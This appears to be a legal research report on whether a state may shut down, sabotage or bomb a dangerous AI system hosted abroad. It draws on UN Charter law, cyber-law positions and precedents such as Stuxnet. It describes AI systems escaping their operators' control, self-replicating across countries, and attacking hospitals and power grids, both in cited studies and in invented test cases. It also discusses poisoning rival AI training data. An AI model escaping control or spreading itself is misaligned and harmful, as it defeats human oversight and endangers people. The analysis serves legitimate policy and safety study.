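# The international law of striking or shutting down a dangerous AI in another country

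## The emergency, three test cases and the rules that apply

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can run on computers in one country and cause damage in another. If such a system escaped its operators' control and the country where the computers are located did not stop it in time, the threatened government would ask its lawyers whether it could legally stop the system itself. Its options could range from a remote command that shuts down a few servers to a missile strike on the data centre that houses them. No treaty deals specifically with this situation, so the lawyers would have to rely on the general law on force between states, which governments developed with armies, border raids and later terrorist groups in mind. In this report, the acting state is the one that shuts down, sabotages or strikes the machines, and the host state is the one where the machines are located.

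Government lawyers can seldom answer such a question with a plain yes or no. One difficulty is deciding how strong the legal case must be before a state uses force, which Wood, in *International Law and the Use of Force*, regards as ultimately a matter of policy. In his March 2003 advice on the invasion of Iraq, for example, the British Attorney General accepted that there was a "reasonable case" for going to war, but added that this did not mean a court would agree. Wood also distinguishes "lawful" from "legitimate". Destroying a machine that was killing thousands could be illegal even though many people might think it right.

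### What makes the emergency unusual

Researchers call this kind of emergency "loss of control". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Nothing on that scale has happened, although AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) caused real but much smaller incidents in 2026. Gruetzemacher sets geopolitics aside but remarks in passing that a response will need "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The legal question concerns the unilateral violations.

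The first difficulty is speed. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide, and the proposed remedy for accidental ones is automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A government can install these on its own networks but not in another country's data centre, where it usually has to ask that country's government to act, wait for a reply and may be refused.

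An AI that copies itself to other machines is harder to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward so long as the AI stays inside data centres. If it spreads, each copy has to be disabled. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report a chain of copies across four countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, on machines they had set up to be vulnerable.

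The law on the use of force governs relations between states, but companies will often own the servers and the AI, and a willing host government may lack the power to have them switched off quickly. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of such powers, concludes that this would hardly work in an actual emergency, because the power is scattered across the whole government with no dedicated institution behind it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, has the most complete division of responsibilities the survey found. A host government that asks for more time may therefore be stalling, or it may really be looking for someone with the authority to order the shutdown.

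### What the players knew in RAND's exercise

The remaining difficulty is evidence. Some comes from crisis exercises about advanced AI run by RAND, an American policy research institute; Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the one closest to the lawyer's question. In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 people played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

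In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar reports are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the players know that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives remain unknown.

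The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, but found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. However, they did not know which systems the government could shut down, and they realised they would need help from private companies, some of them foreign. Their ideas for attacking the AI itself ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent but had none.

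Smith and colleagues list seven issues central to the discussions, but whether the United States could lawfully act against machines in another country is not one of them. Four short sessions, with facts that the designers chose, are weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave. The point about attribution is stronger because it came up in all four sessions and because the law also depends on who was responsible. A state that launched an attack is in a very different legal position from one that merely houses the servers.

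### Three test cases

The three invented cases below test the law by assuming that the acting state knows which system it is dealing with and where the system runs, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly legal.

Case 1 is an attack under way. A company's AI, running in a data centre in the host state, is disabling hospitals and power supplies in the acting state. Forty people have died. No evidence shows that the host government ordered or wanted the attack, and it asks for 48 hours to deal with the problem itself.

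Case 2 is a dangerous training run. Training is the computation that produces a new AI system. A state-backed project in the host state is 21 days from completing a system that the acting state's intelligence agencies think nobody could control. No one has been harmed. The agencies may be right, but they have only a forecast about a system that does not yet exist.

In case 3, copies of the system from case 1 are now running on servers in five other states, none of which had any part in building it or in the attack. Stopping the system means acting in all five.

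In case 1 the harm is clear, but the host state may be doing its best. In case 2 the host government is behind the project, so it is easier to hold responsible, but there are no victims. Case 3 has victims, as in case 1, but involves several innocent host states.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

All three cases start from Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty that binds almost every state. Members must refrain from "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political ...". A state that wants only to switch off some machines, not to take territory or change a government, might argue that its force is not "against" another state's territorial integrity or political independence.

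Most specialists would reject that reading, and the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) gives the reasons. (The association is a worldwide society of international lawyers, and Wood chaired the committee that wrote the report.) The drafters added the words about territory and independence to reassure weaker states, not to narrow the ban. At the San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the Charter, the stated aim was "an absolute all-inclusive prohibition".

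Force on another state's territory can still be lawful on three grounds, the simplest of which is consent. The committee points out that consent is not strictly an exception, because force that the territorial government has agreed to does not breach Article 2(4). The consent must come from the government, not the data centre's owner, and a host state that asks for 48 hours has not consented.

The UN Security Council can also authorise force. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could plausibly cover a data centre's network links. If such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", Article 42 permits action by air, sea or land forces. The Charter's drafters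 expected member states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but states never did. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". In the committee's view, authorisation cannot be implied.

A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on using force. A permanent member running the project in case 2 could therefore block any authorisation of force against it.

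The remaining option is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs ...". "Collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and the defending state must report its actions to the Council immediately. For a rogue AI, nearly all the difficulty lies in the words "armed attack occurs". It is unclear whether the conduct of a machine that no government directs can be an armed attack, and the present tense of "occurs" makes it harder for a state to justify acting 21 days early.

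Some governments, chiefly the British according to Wood, have claimed a further right to use force to avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. This claimed right does not appear in the Charter and remains controversial. Force as punishment is illegal, so once the AI in case 1 is off, the acting state may not bomb the data centre to punish the host.

### Treaty and custom

These rules also come from sources other than the Charter. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gives the standard list of sources of international law: treaties, custom (defined as "a general practice accepted as law") and general principles of law. Court decisions and the writings of leading scholars are subsidiary aids for determining what the rules are.

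The International Court of Justice considered how treaty and custom fit together in its 1986 judgment in the *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its ports and backing the contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every affected treaty party was before the court. El Salvador would have been affected and was not a party to the case, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter and applied custom instead. They held that a customary rule continues to exist separately even where a treaty has the same content, and that the Charter's principles on force match custom in essentials. They relied on states' consent to General Assembly resolutions, above all the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970,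 as evidence that states accept the ban on force as binding. They found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken the customary ban.

A state that uses force against an AI abroad cannot count on a court lacking jurisdiction over the UN Charter, because customary law may contain the same ban on force. If the state claims self-defence, its action must also be necessary and proportionate. These conditions come from custom and do not appear in Article 51, and both parties accepted them in the Nicaragua case. Since custom grows out of what states do and accept, other governments' reactions to the first strike on an AI data centre would become evidence of what the law permits.

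### Starting a fight and fighting it

All of these rules belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on whether a state may resort to force. A separate body of rules, called *jus in bello*, international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives three reasons for keeping the two strictly apart. First, the rules on fighting exist for situations in which somebody has probably broken the ban on force. Second, the people caught up in the fighting are not to blame for that breach. Third, states at war never agree on who the aggressor is, so rules that protected only the innocent side would protect nobody.

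Both sides therefore have the same duties. An acting state would break the law of armed conflict if it deliberately attacked the host's civilians, even if its claim of self-defence were perfect. Its captured soldiers would keep their protection under these rules even if it had no such claim. Proportionality is often confused because it has a different meaning in each body of law, and a strike on a data centre could be proportionate in one sense but not the other. In self-defence, it means using no more force than it takes to end the attack. In the law of armed conflict, it means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

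### The order of the tests

The tests form a sequence because each answer determines the next question. If the planned shutdown does not amount to force, Article 2(4) does not apply, and only lesser rules, such as respect for the host's sovereignty, restrict it. If it does amount to force, and neither the host nor the Security Council has agreed to it, the acting state must justify it as self-defence. That state must then show that harm done by an AI can be an armed attack and, if the harm has not yet occurred, that the attack is imminent enough. The legal texts settle little of this, so how governments judged earlier strikes on dangerous technology matters a good deal.

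The lawyer next considers the host state, because a right of self-defence does not automatically allow force on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody, and then the limits on how much force the acting state may use and what it may hit. If self-defence fails at any of these points, the lawyer can still argue necessity, which excuses breaking an obligation in order to save an essential interest, or countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts against a state that has broken the law first. Some writers think these rules are too restrictive and want states to agree in advance on a right to sabotage or strike dangerous AI projects. Without such an agreement, the acting state decides alone, and the Security Council, the courts and other governments judge the decision afterwards.

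## Which ways of stopping a foreign AI count as force

Only some ways of stopping an AI abroad fall under the ban on force. Two less familiar rules cover much of the rest. One requires states to respect each other's sovereignty. The other, called non-intervention, forbids them to coerce each other in matters that each may decide for itself. A good motive has little bearing on whether a state has broken any of these rules. The state may have an excellent justification for switching off a machine that is killing people, but it needs one only if doing so breaks a rule.

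### Measures taken at home

Asking the operator to switch the system off breaks no rule, since the operator can refuse. That changes if the acting state threatens to bomb the data centre unless the operator complies, because Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as force.

The next step up is to withdraw what the acting state's own companies supply, such as cloud computing or new chips. Microsoft did something similar in October 2025, when it cut an Israeli military unit's access to cloud services. The unit had reportedly used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls in the Netherlands, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A government that ordered such a cut-off would not be using force. The Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, according to *Use of force* from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence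 research centre that collects governments' published positions. The Dutch position quotes two advisory bodies as saying that suspending trade or freezing assets can hurt a state badly, but that nobody has so far treated it as force.

This reasoning covers only the refusal to supply. If the acting state sends a disabling command to chips already in the host state, it is acting on machines there, whoever made them.

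### The dispute over sovereignty

Every measure further up the scale takes effect inside the host state and so may violate its sovereignty. Van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists two ways this can happen, both taken from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a manual on cyber operations published in 2017 by a group of experts convened by the CCDCOE. Governments often follow the manual, but it is not binding. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity, or interfere with or take over the functions of its government. Law enforcement is one of those functions, so a foreign agency that shuts down servers because the local police have not done so is arguably doing police work on another state's territory, even if nothing breaks.

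Governments disagree about whether a violation of sovereignty is illegal in itself. The British government regards sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, such as the ban on force, and thinks a state cannot breach it separately from those rules. A commentary from the European Society of International Law calls the UK the "arch sceptic" and explains that, on the British view, a violation of sovereignty is only a political matter.

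Most states that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule of its own, though Britain does not. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey by Kasper and Veersalu, who found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had a position on record, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most of the 27 accept the separate rule, and Britain has only "some support" from the United States for rejecting it. Brazil and China, outside the alliance, side with the majority. Lahmann, in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, attributes one challenge to the majority view to the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That grouping seems too broad, because two of the five, Canada and New Zealand, accept a separate rule. New Zealand's position, as recorded in CCDCOE's *National position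 of New Zealand (2020)*, is that only further state practice will settle the rule's limits.

States that accept the rule also disagree about how serious an operation must be to break it. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* describes a range of positions. France considers any cyberattack by a foreign state on French systems a breach. Canada requires significant harmful effects. It thinks an operation is probably not a violation if the victim only has to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system, but is one if physical parts have to be repaired or replaced. Germany also disregards negligible effects but accepts that a purely software-related failure can be serious enough.

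Canada and New Zealand also leave some room for defence. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand's updated 2025 position permits necessary measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. The acting state in case 1 would cite this passage, but it would have to argue that a runaway AI is a "malicious cyber actor", a term the drafters presumably meant for people. In case 3, if Canada and France were among the five host states, wiping one copy from one rented server in each country might be lawful in Canada's view and a breach in France's.

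### Corrupting the training data

An AI system learns from its training data, so a saboteur who tampers with the data can make the finished system unreliable. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, argue that the United States could do this to China's AI development without breaking international law, though they do not recommend it.

Corn and Jensen set out the argument briefly in a 2024 post, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They think data poisoning is unlikely ever to amount to force, so the acting state would not have to claim self-defence. An operation breaches the rule of non-intervention only if it is coercive and targets matters that a state may decide freely, its *domaine réservé*. The standard example, given in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, is a foreign state that alters the votes recorded in an election. For Corn and Jensen, the intended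 outcome decides whether tampering with data is coercive. It could be if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away some protected prerogative, but otherwise it need not be. They add that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage. Carefully designed operations could therefore stay below every threshold.

The claim about force is the best supported part, at least where the poisoned system does no physical harm. Australia's test includes indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect. If the saboteurs know that the system will control a power grid, and people die when it fails, the operation could count as force. This concern is stronger in case 2 than in Corn and Jensen's example, because the agencies in case 2 think that nobody could control the finished system and so would struggle to guarantee what a damaged version would do.

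The argument is weaker on sovereignty. The 2024 post discusses force, then non-intervention, and concludes that international law "would not foreclose" such operations. That follows only if sovereignty is not a separate rule, or if the effects are too small to violate it. China, the target Corn and Jensen have in mind, rejects the first premise. Its published position is that unauthorised penetration of networks on its territory is wrongful when it causes disruption or damage.

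The rule of non-intervention also becomes a problem when the acting state aims to stop a project rather than slow a competitor down. In case 2, the host government has chosen to back the training run, and the acting state wants to take that choice away. This looks coercive under Corn and Jensen's own test of intended outcome. The acting state could reply that no government is free to build something that may kill people abroad, but it would then have to prove the danger.

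A state that misjudges the thresholds would have few ways to justify its sabotage under Corn and Jensen's analysis. They consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI amounts to an imminent armed attack, so self-defence is unavailable, and in most cases they see no prohibited intervention by China that would justify countermeasures. The sabotage itself therefore has to be lawful. This favours small, precise interference, which may delay a training run by a few weeks but is unlikely to end it.

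### The scale-and-effects test

No government disputes that a cyber operation can be force. The accepted test is the operation's "scale and effects", meaning how much harm it does and of what kind. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is force if its harm is similar in kind and extent to that of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. The manual takes the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment, where the judges used it to identify an armed attack, a graver category than force.

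Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found no state that objects to the test and a growing number that expressly adopt it. Schmitt edited the manual, so he is not a neutral judge of how governments received it, but the states' own positions support the finding. The 55 members of the African Union, for example, ask whether an operation is comparable to a conventional act of violence.

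The test works well for physical harm. American officials cite causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. Israel's example is hacking a railway so that trains collide. In each case, explosives would have produced much the same result.

It is much less helpful when nothing breaks. The Nicaragua judgment shows that force need not be directly destructive, since the court treated arming and training another state's rebels as force in itself. The Tallinn experts therefore listed factors that governments would probably weigh in unclear cases:

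- severity, the only factor that can settle the matter alone;
- how soon the effects appear, how directly the operation causes them and how easily anyone can measure them;
- how deeply the operation intrudes into the target's systems;
- whether it is military in character and how closely a state is involved;
- whether the law generally permits acts of that kind, as it does economic pressure;
- the political situation, the attacker's identity and record, and the nature of the target.

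Suppose a military cyber unit breaks into a data centre in case 1 and switches the AI off within minutes. The operation is immediate, direct, invasive, military and run by a state, all of which point towards force. Severity points the other way if the only loss is the AI itself. The list gives no weights, so it doesn't settle whether the operation counts as force. It was also meant to predict how governments would react, and the Dutch government says the factors are not binding legal criteria. Schmitt and Pakkam admit that states pick the factors they like and sometimes add their own.

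*Article 51 and cyberspace* (Martynova, 2025) describes two other tests that scholars have proposed. One looks at the instrument used. The other looks at the target, so an attack on critical infrastructure could count as force because of what it hits. The target-based test would matter here because Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, so even a modest intrusion into one might count as force. Martynova warns that this test could make the ban on force too broad while states do not agree on what is "critical".

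### Why nobody has officially called Stuxnet force

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for sabotaging a dangerous technology by computer. This malicious software, discovered in 2010 and reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed them running normally. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper.

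Many scholars call this force because wrecking a thousand machines is physical damage, which fits the test closely. Few lawyers would hesitate to call it force if saboteurs had used explosives. Yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has called this force. Brazil observed in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had called any cyberattack a violation of the ban on force.

Governments may have stayed silent about Stuxnet for political reasons. A victim that alleges force has to say who did it, and its own public may then expect it to retaliate. The states that reportedly carried out the operation had no reason to accuse themselves. The silence leaves the scholars' view without the official support that would settle the point, but it does not show that governments thought Stuxnet lawful. In 2020, Iran published its position that causing widespread and grave material damage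 by cyber means is force. Ruining the processors in case 2 by remote command would be very similar to Stuxnet, and the acting state should not count on the host state staying silent.

### Disabling a data centre without breaking anything

Most remote shutdowns would leave the hardware intact. The Tallinn experts treated a loss of functionality as a kind of damage, but national statements often don't make clear whether such a loss can count as force, according to Just Security's *New Zealand Pushes the Dialogue on International Cyber Law Forward*.

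Norway and Ireland go furthest toward treating operations without physical damage as force. Norway thinks that digital sabotage of a power grid, a telecommunications network or the banking system may be force if it severely disrupts the country, and Ireland includes significant impairment of critical infrastructure. France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be force. The Netherlands does not rule it out for an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact, and Denmark gives the example of a malfunctioning financial system. Italy calls the question controversial but sees an argument for including interruptions of essential services. Israel ties force to expected physical damage, injury or death, and says only that there may be room to examine other effects. The United States also focuses on physical consequences. Nearly all the governments with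 more expansive positions use wording such as "may" or "cannot be ruled out", which commits them to very little while leaving them free to make the argument later.

Shutting down a data centre that runs a hospital's systems counts as force even under the narrow American test if patients die as a result and the link between the shutdown and the deaths is close enough. An acting state that knows about the hospital cannot say that it only turned off some computers. Shutting down a data centre that runs a bank's systems usually causes no death or damage, so whether it counts as force depends on whether one follows Norway or the United States.

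The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf caused outages that affected banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Eleven days later, the centres in the United Arab Emirates were still not working normally. Those were physical strikes, but customers who cannot reach their bank would suffer the same loss if a cyber operation had caused the outage. Schmitt and Pakkam think, however, that other states would be unlikely to treat a temporary denial of service as force, even after a very invasive operation.

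The acting state in case 1 will want to argue that the AI's disabling of its hospitals and power supplies is comparable to an armed assault. The more that argument relies on loss of function, the harder it is for the state to deny that its own shutdown of a data centre serving the host's hospitals is force. It can avoid this problem by disabling only the servers that run the AI, if it can tell them apart from the others. Hiring private hackers does not help, because what they do on the state's instructions counts as the state's own conduct.

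### Power, cooling, agents and aircraft

Cutting a data centre's power or cooling by cyber means is more likely to count as force. Equipment may overheat and fail, which would make the operation similar to Stuxnet, and the effects may spread to other users of the same supply. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a hypothetical case in which one state's intelligence services bring down part of another's electricity grid, and tests it against all three rules. Poland's position gives permanent and significant damage to a power plant as an example of what may be force. A brief cut that affects only the data centre and lets the machines restart unharmed should be treated like the remote shutdowns above.

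The dispute over remote operations is largely irrelevant if the acting state sends people. The Czech Republic, for instance, treats a cyber operation by another state's agents as a violation of sovereignty if they are physically present on its territory. Most lawyers would probably count the deliberate destruction of a whole data centre as force. Smashing one rack of servers is less certain, since some writers think that force requires a minimum intensity. States have often preferred to keep such operations quiet. Corn and Jensen recall the "Black Tom" explosion of 1916, when German saboteurs destroyed war supplies in New York harbour while the United States was still neutral.

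An air strike is force under any interpretation of the law. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombardment of another state's territory and makes no exception for privately owned buildings. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran would need a justification for those strikes whether or not the facilities served any military purpose.

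In the table below, "force-level" refers to the legal justifications for using force, which are consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence. If an action falls below the level of force, the acting state can also try to justify it as a countermeasure or by pleading necessity.

| Action | Rule engaged | Justification then needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the operator to switch off | None, unless a threat of force backs the request | None |
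| Revoking cloud or chip access from home | Normally none, though a trade treaty may forbid it | Normally none |
| Corrupting training data | Sovereignty, on the majority view; non-intervention if the aim is to override the host's choice; force only if serious physical harm is foreseeable | Consent, countermeasures or necessity; force-level if people are likely to die |
| Remotely disabling servers | Sovereignty, on the majority view, if the effects are significant; non-intervention if coercive; force if people die and, for some states, if essential services fail | Consent, countermeasures or necessity; force-level if lives or essential services depend on the servers |
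| Cutting power or cooling by cyber means | As for disabling servers, but force if it causes serious damage to equipment | Force-level, unless the cut is brief and harmless |
| Sending agents to destroy hardware | Sovereignty; probably force, unless the damage is slight | Force-level in most cases |
| Air strike | Force | Force-level |

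## When harm done by an AI is an armed attack

A state that wants to bomb a data centre abroad without the host state's consent or a Security Council resolution has to show that it is defending itself against an armed attack. Here the "scale and effects" test applies to the AI's conduct rather than the acting state's, and the threshold is higher. The state must also deal with the possibility that nobody meant a runaway AI to hurt anyone.

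### The gravity threshold

The Nicaragua judgment of 1986 separates "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, such as a "mere frontier incident". The distinction affected the outcome because the United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had allegedly armed. The court held that supplying rebels with weapons may be an unlawful use of force but is not an armed attack.

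The judges did not specify a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Later decisions give only a few reference points, which suggest that the setting matters as well as the number of deaths. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, between Iran and the United States, the same court did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body, found in 2005 that border clashes between small infantry units were not an armed attack, even when soldiers died.

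The United States rejects the threshold. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Supporters of this view argue that the threshold bars a victim of lesser force from responding with force, so an aggressor can keep using force as long as each use is small. Defenders of the threshold answer that this gap is deliberate, because it stops a border clash from becoming a war. Few governments have followed the American view, and a state that relied on it before the International Court of Justice would probably lose. Even the American view requires the harm to amount to force, so it would not permit self-defence against an AI that only breaks in and reads files.

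### How digital harm counts

Harm is easiest to classify when it involves deaths or physical damage. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people, or significantly damages property. It excludes data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services. It also counts foreseeable consequences, so if someone tampers with a water purification plant, the illnesses the water later causes are part of the attack's effects.

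Governments agree less on whether the loss of essential services, without deaths, can be an armed attack. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage. Its examples include a failure of critical infrastructure that paralyses large parts of the country's activity. The Dutch government wrote the same year that there was no international consensus on whether a cyberattack is an armed attack if it has very serious consequences but causes no deaths or physical damage.

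Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, takes the middle position that impairing computers or deleting data can be force but crashing a stock market cannot, because the ban is fundamentally a ban on violence. Buchan also thinks an operation must be sufficiently serious to count as force. The paper deals with Article 2(4) and not with armed attacks, but an armed attack is a grave form of force, so harm that is not force cannot be an armed attack.

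When a cyberattack disrupts a hospital, it can be hard to prove that the attack caused a death. In September 2020, ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) crippled the university hospital in Düsseldorf. An ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city instead, and she died. German prosecutors considered a homicide charge but dropped it because they could not show that the delay had caused her death. A government claiming self-defense does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof, but it does carry the burden of proof. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice found the American evidence that Iran had laid the mine that struck a US warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and ruled that this was not enough.

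### Adding up many small harms

An AI that spreads could do modest damage in hundreds of places, with no single incident serious enough to be an armed attack. Lawyers call the argument for adding such incidents together "accumulation of events". The International Court of Justice has never found an armed attack on this basis, but its wording does not rule it out. In the Nicaragua case it considered whether border incursions amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and in the Oil Platforms case it found that the incidents were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively".

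Support for accumulation is stronger for cyber operations. NATO's members agreed at their 2021 summit that significant cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. France accepts accumulation if the attacks are coordinated and come from one entity or several acting in concert. The Tallinn experts likewise required the incidents to be related and to come from the same originator or from originators working together.

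States wrote these conditions with hostile governments and hacking groups in mind. Copies of one AI pursuing one task seem to count as a single originator, at least while they behave alike. If two unrelated agents from different companies each disabled a clinic in the same week, they would seem to be separate originators, and the victim would have to assess each incident separately. It is harder to classify copies that now behave differently, since no one has said whether a common origin is enough without coordination.

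### Whether an attack needs someone who means it

With missiles and tanks, intention is usually obvious, so lawyers have rarely had to ask whether the law requires it. Most of those who have considered the question for Article 2(4) think it does. As Buchan explains, "intention" can mean at least three things here:

- Specific intent means that the state meant to hit the very target it hit.
- Hostile intent means that it meant to use force against the state it hit, even if it struck the wrong building there.
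- General intent means that it meant to use force against somebody. A missile aimed at one country that lands in another breaches the ban, but one that a technical fault launches does not.

Most specialists think that a use of force requires hostile intent. Henderson, one of the scholars Buchan discusses, points out that unlawful intervention requires coercion and that "unintentional coercion" sounds like a contradiction, so if force is a type of intervention, it should require intention too. Others rely on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which condemned war as an instrument of national policy. Still others argue that because a threat of force requires intention, the use of force should too, since the same article bans both.

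Buchan rejects the arguments for requiring intention and favours objective responsibility, under which a state breaches the ban if its conduct causes forcible effects, whatever it intended. Buchan's reasons are that the Charter's ban is wider than the Pact's and that a state can use violence without trying to coerce anyone. Requiring intention would also leave gaps where AI is most likely to go wrong, for example when a defensive system malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. Victims would find it very hard to prove what a state had intended.

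Both sides of the debate over intent cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft using outdated maps bombed the embassy and killed several Chinese nationals. China did not expressly allege a breach of the ban on force, and those who think a breach requires hostile intent take this as a sign that such intent was missing. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. These speeches are weak evidence, because a diplomat condemning a bombing has little reason to choose between theories of fault.

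Buchan's better evidence is the many recent official statements on cyber operations, none of which makes intention a condition of unlawful force. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". But governments wrote these statements mainly about operations that states launch on purpose, and the United States lists intent as one relevant factor. The International Court of Justice could have clarified the matter when Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" or "reasonable mistake" about who owned the Bakassi Peninsula, which Nigerian troops had occupied, but it decided the case without doing so.

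### The case against treating a malfunction as an attack

The argument that intention matters is stronger for armed attacks than for force in general. In the Oil Platforms case, the court noted that nobody had shown that the mine that struck the *Bridgeton*, an American-flagged tanker, was laid with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels. In the Nicaragua case, the judges said they knew too little about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of the border incursions to classify them. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, cites the Nicaragua judgment for the view that whether something counts as an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on the intentions behind it. The cited passage sets out the scale and effects test but does not say that intentions are irrelevant.

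Governments have also shown restraint after accidents. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation. That November, a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, and nobody invoked the alliance's mutual defence clause. These episodes fit the view that a malfunction is not an armed attack, but they don't prove it, since governments may have held back because the harm was too small or was over before anyone could respond.

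The Tallinn experts discussed a closer example, in which one state spies on another's networks and unintentionally does significant damage to critical infrastructure. Most of them thought the lack of intent did not affect whether this was an armed attack. They added that the victim would find it hard to show that a forcible response was necessary. This seems the most workable answer. A state that causes an accident will normally want to stop the damage, so contacting it should achieve more than attacking it, and the victim could rarely use its right to respond with force. But this holds only if somebody can stop the damage, which one cannot assume with an AI.

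### What causation adds

If intention is not required, some other requirement has to keep states from being responsible for every freak accident. For Buchan, that requirement is causation, which has two parts. A state's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Launching a drone is therefore a factual cause of its crash, even if bad weather or a hacker brought the drone down. The conduct is also a legal cause if its link to the harm is close enough for responsibility to be fair.

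Governments differ on how to describe the required link between an operation and the harm. Norway looks at how directly the harm follows, and the United States asks whether the operation "proximately" results in it. Buchan prefers the standard of Australia, New Zealand and the African Union, which depends on what a reasonable state would have expected. A directness test leaves out the knock-on effects typical of cyber operations, and a proximity test is too vague to apply in advance.

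Under this standard, a state is responsible for foreseeable harm even if it took precautions. A state that flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm is responsible for the damage if the drone crashes, but not if freak weather brings it down on a day with a good forecast. Suppose a state plants an AI cyber tool in the isolated network of another state's nuclear facility, and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan would hold the first state responsible for the damage the tool does elsewhere, even if the state had taken reasonable steps to contain it, because such tools are known to escape.

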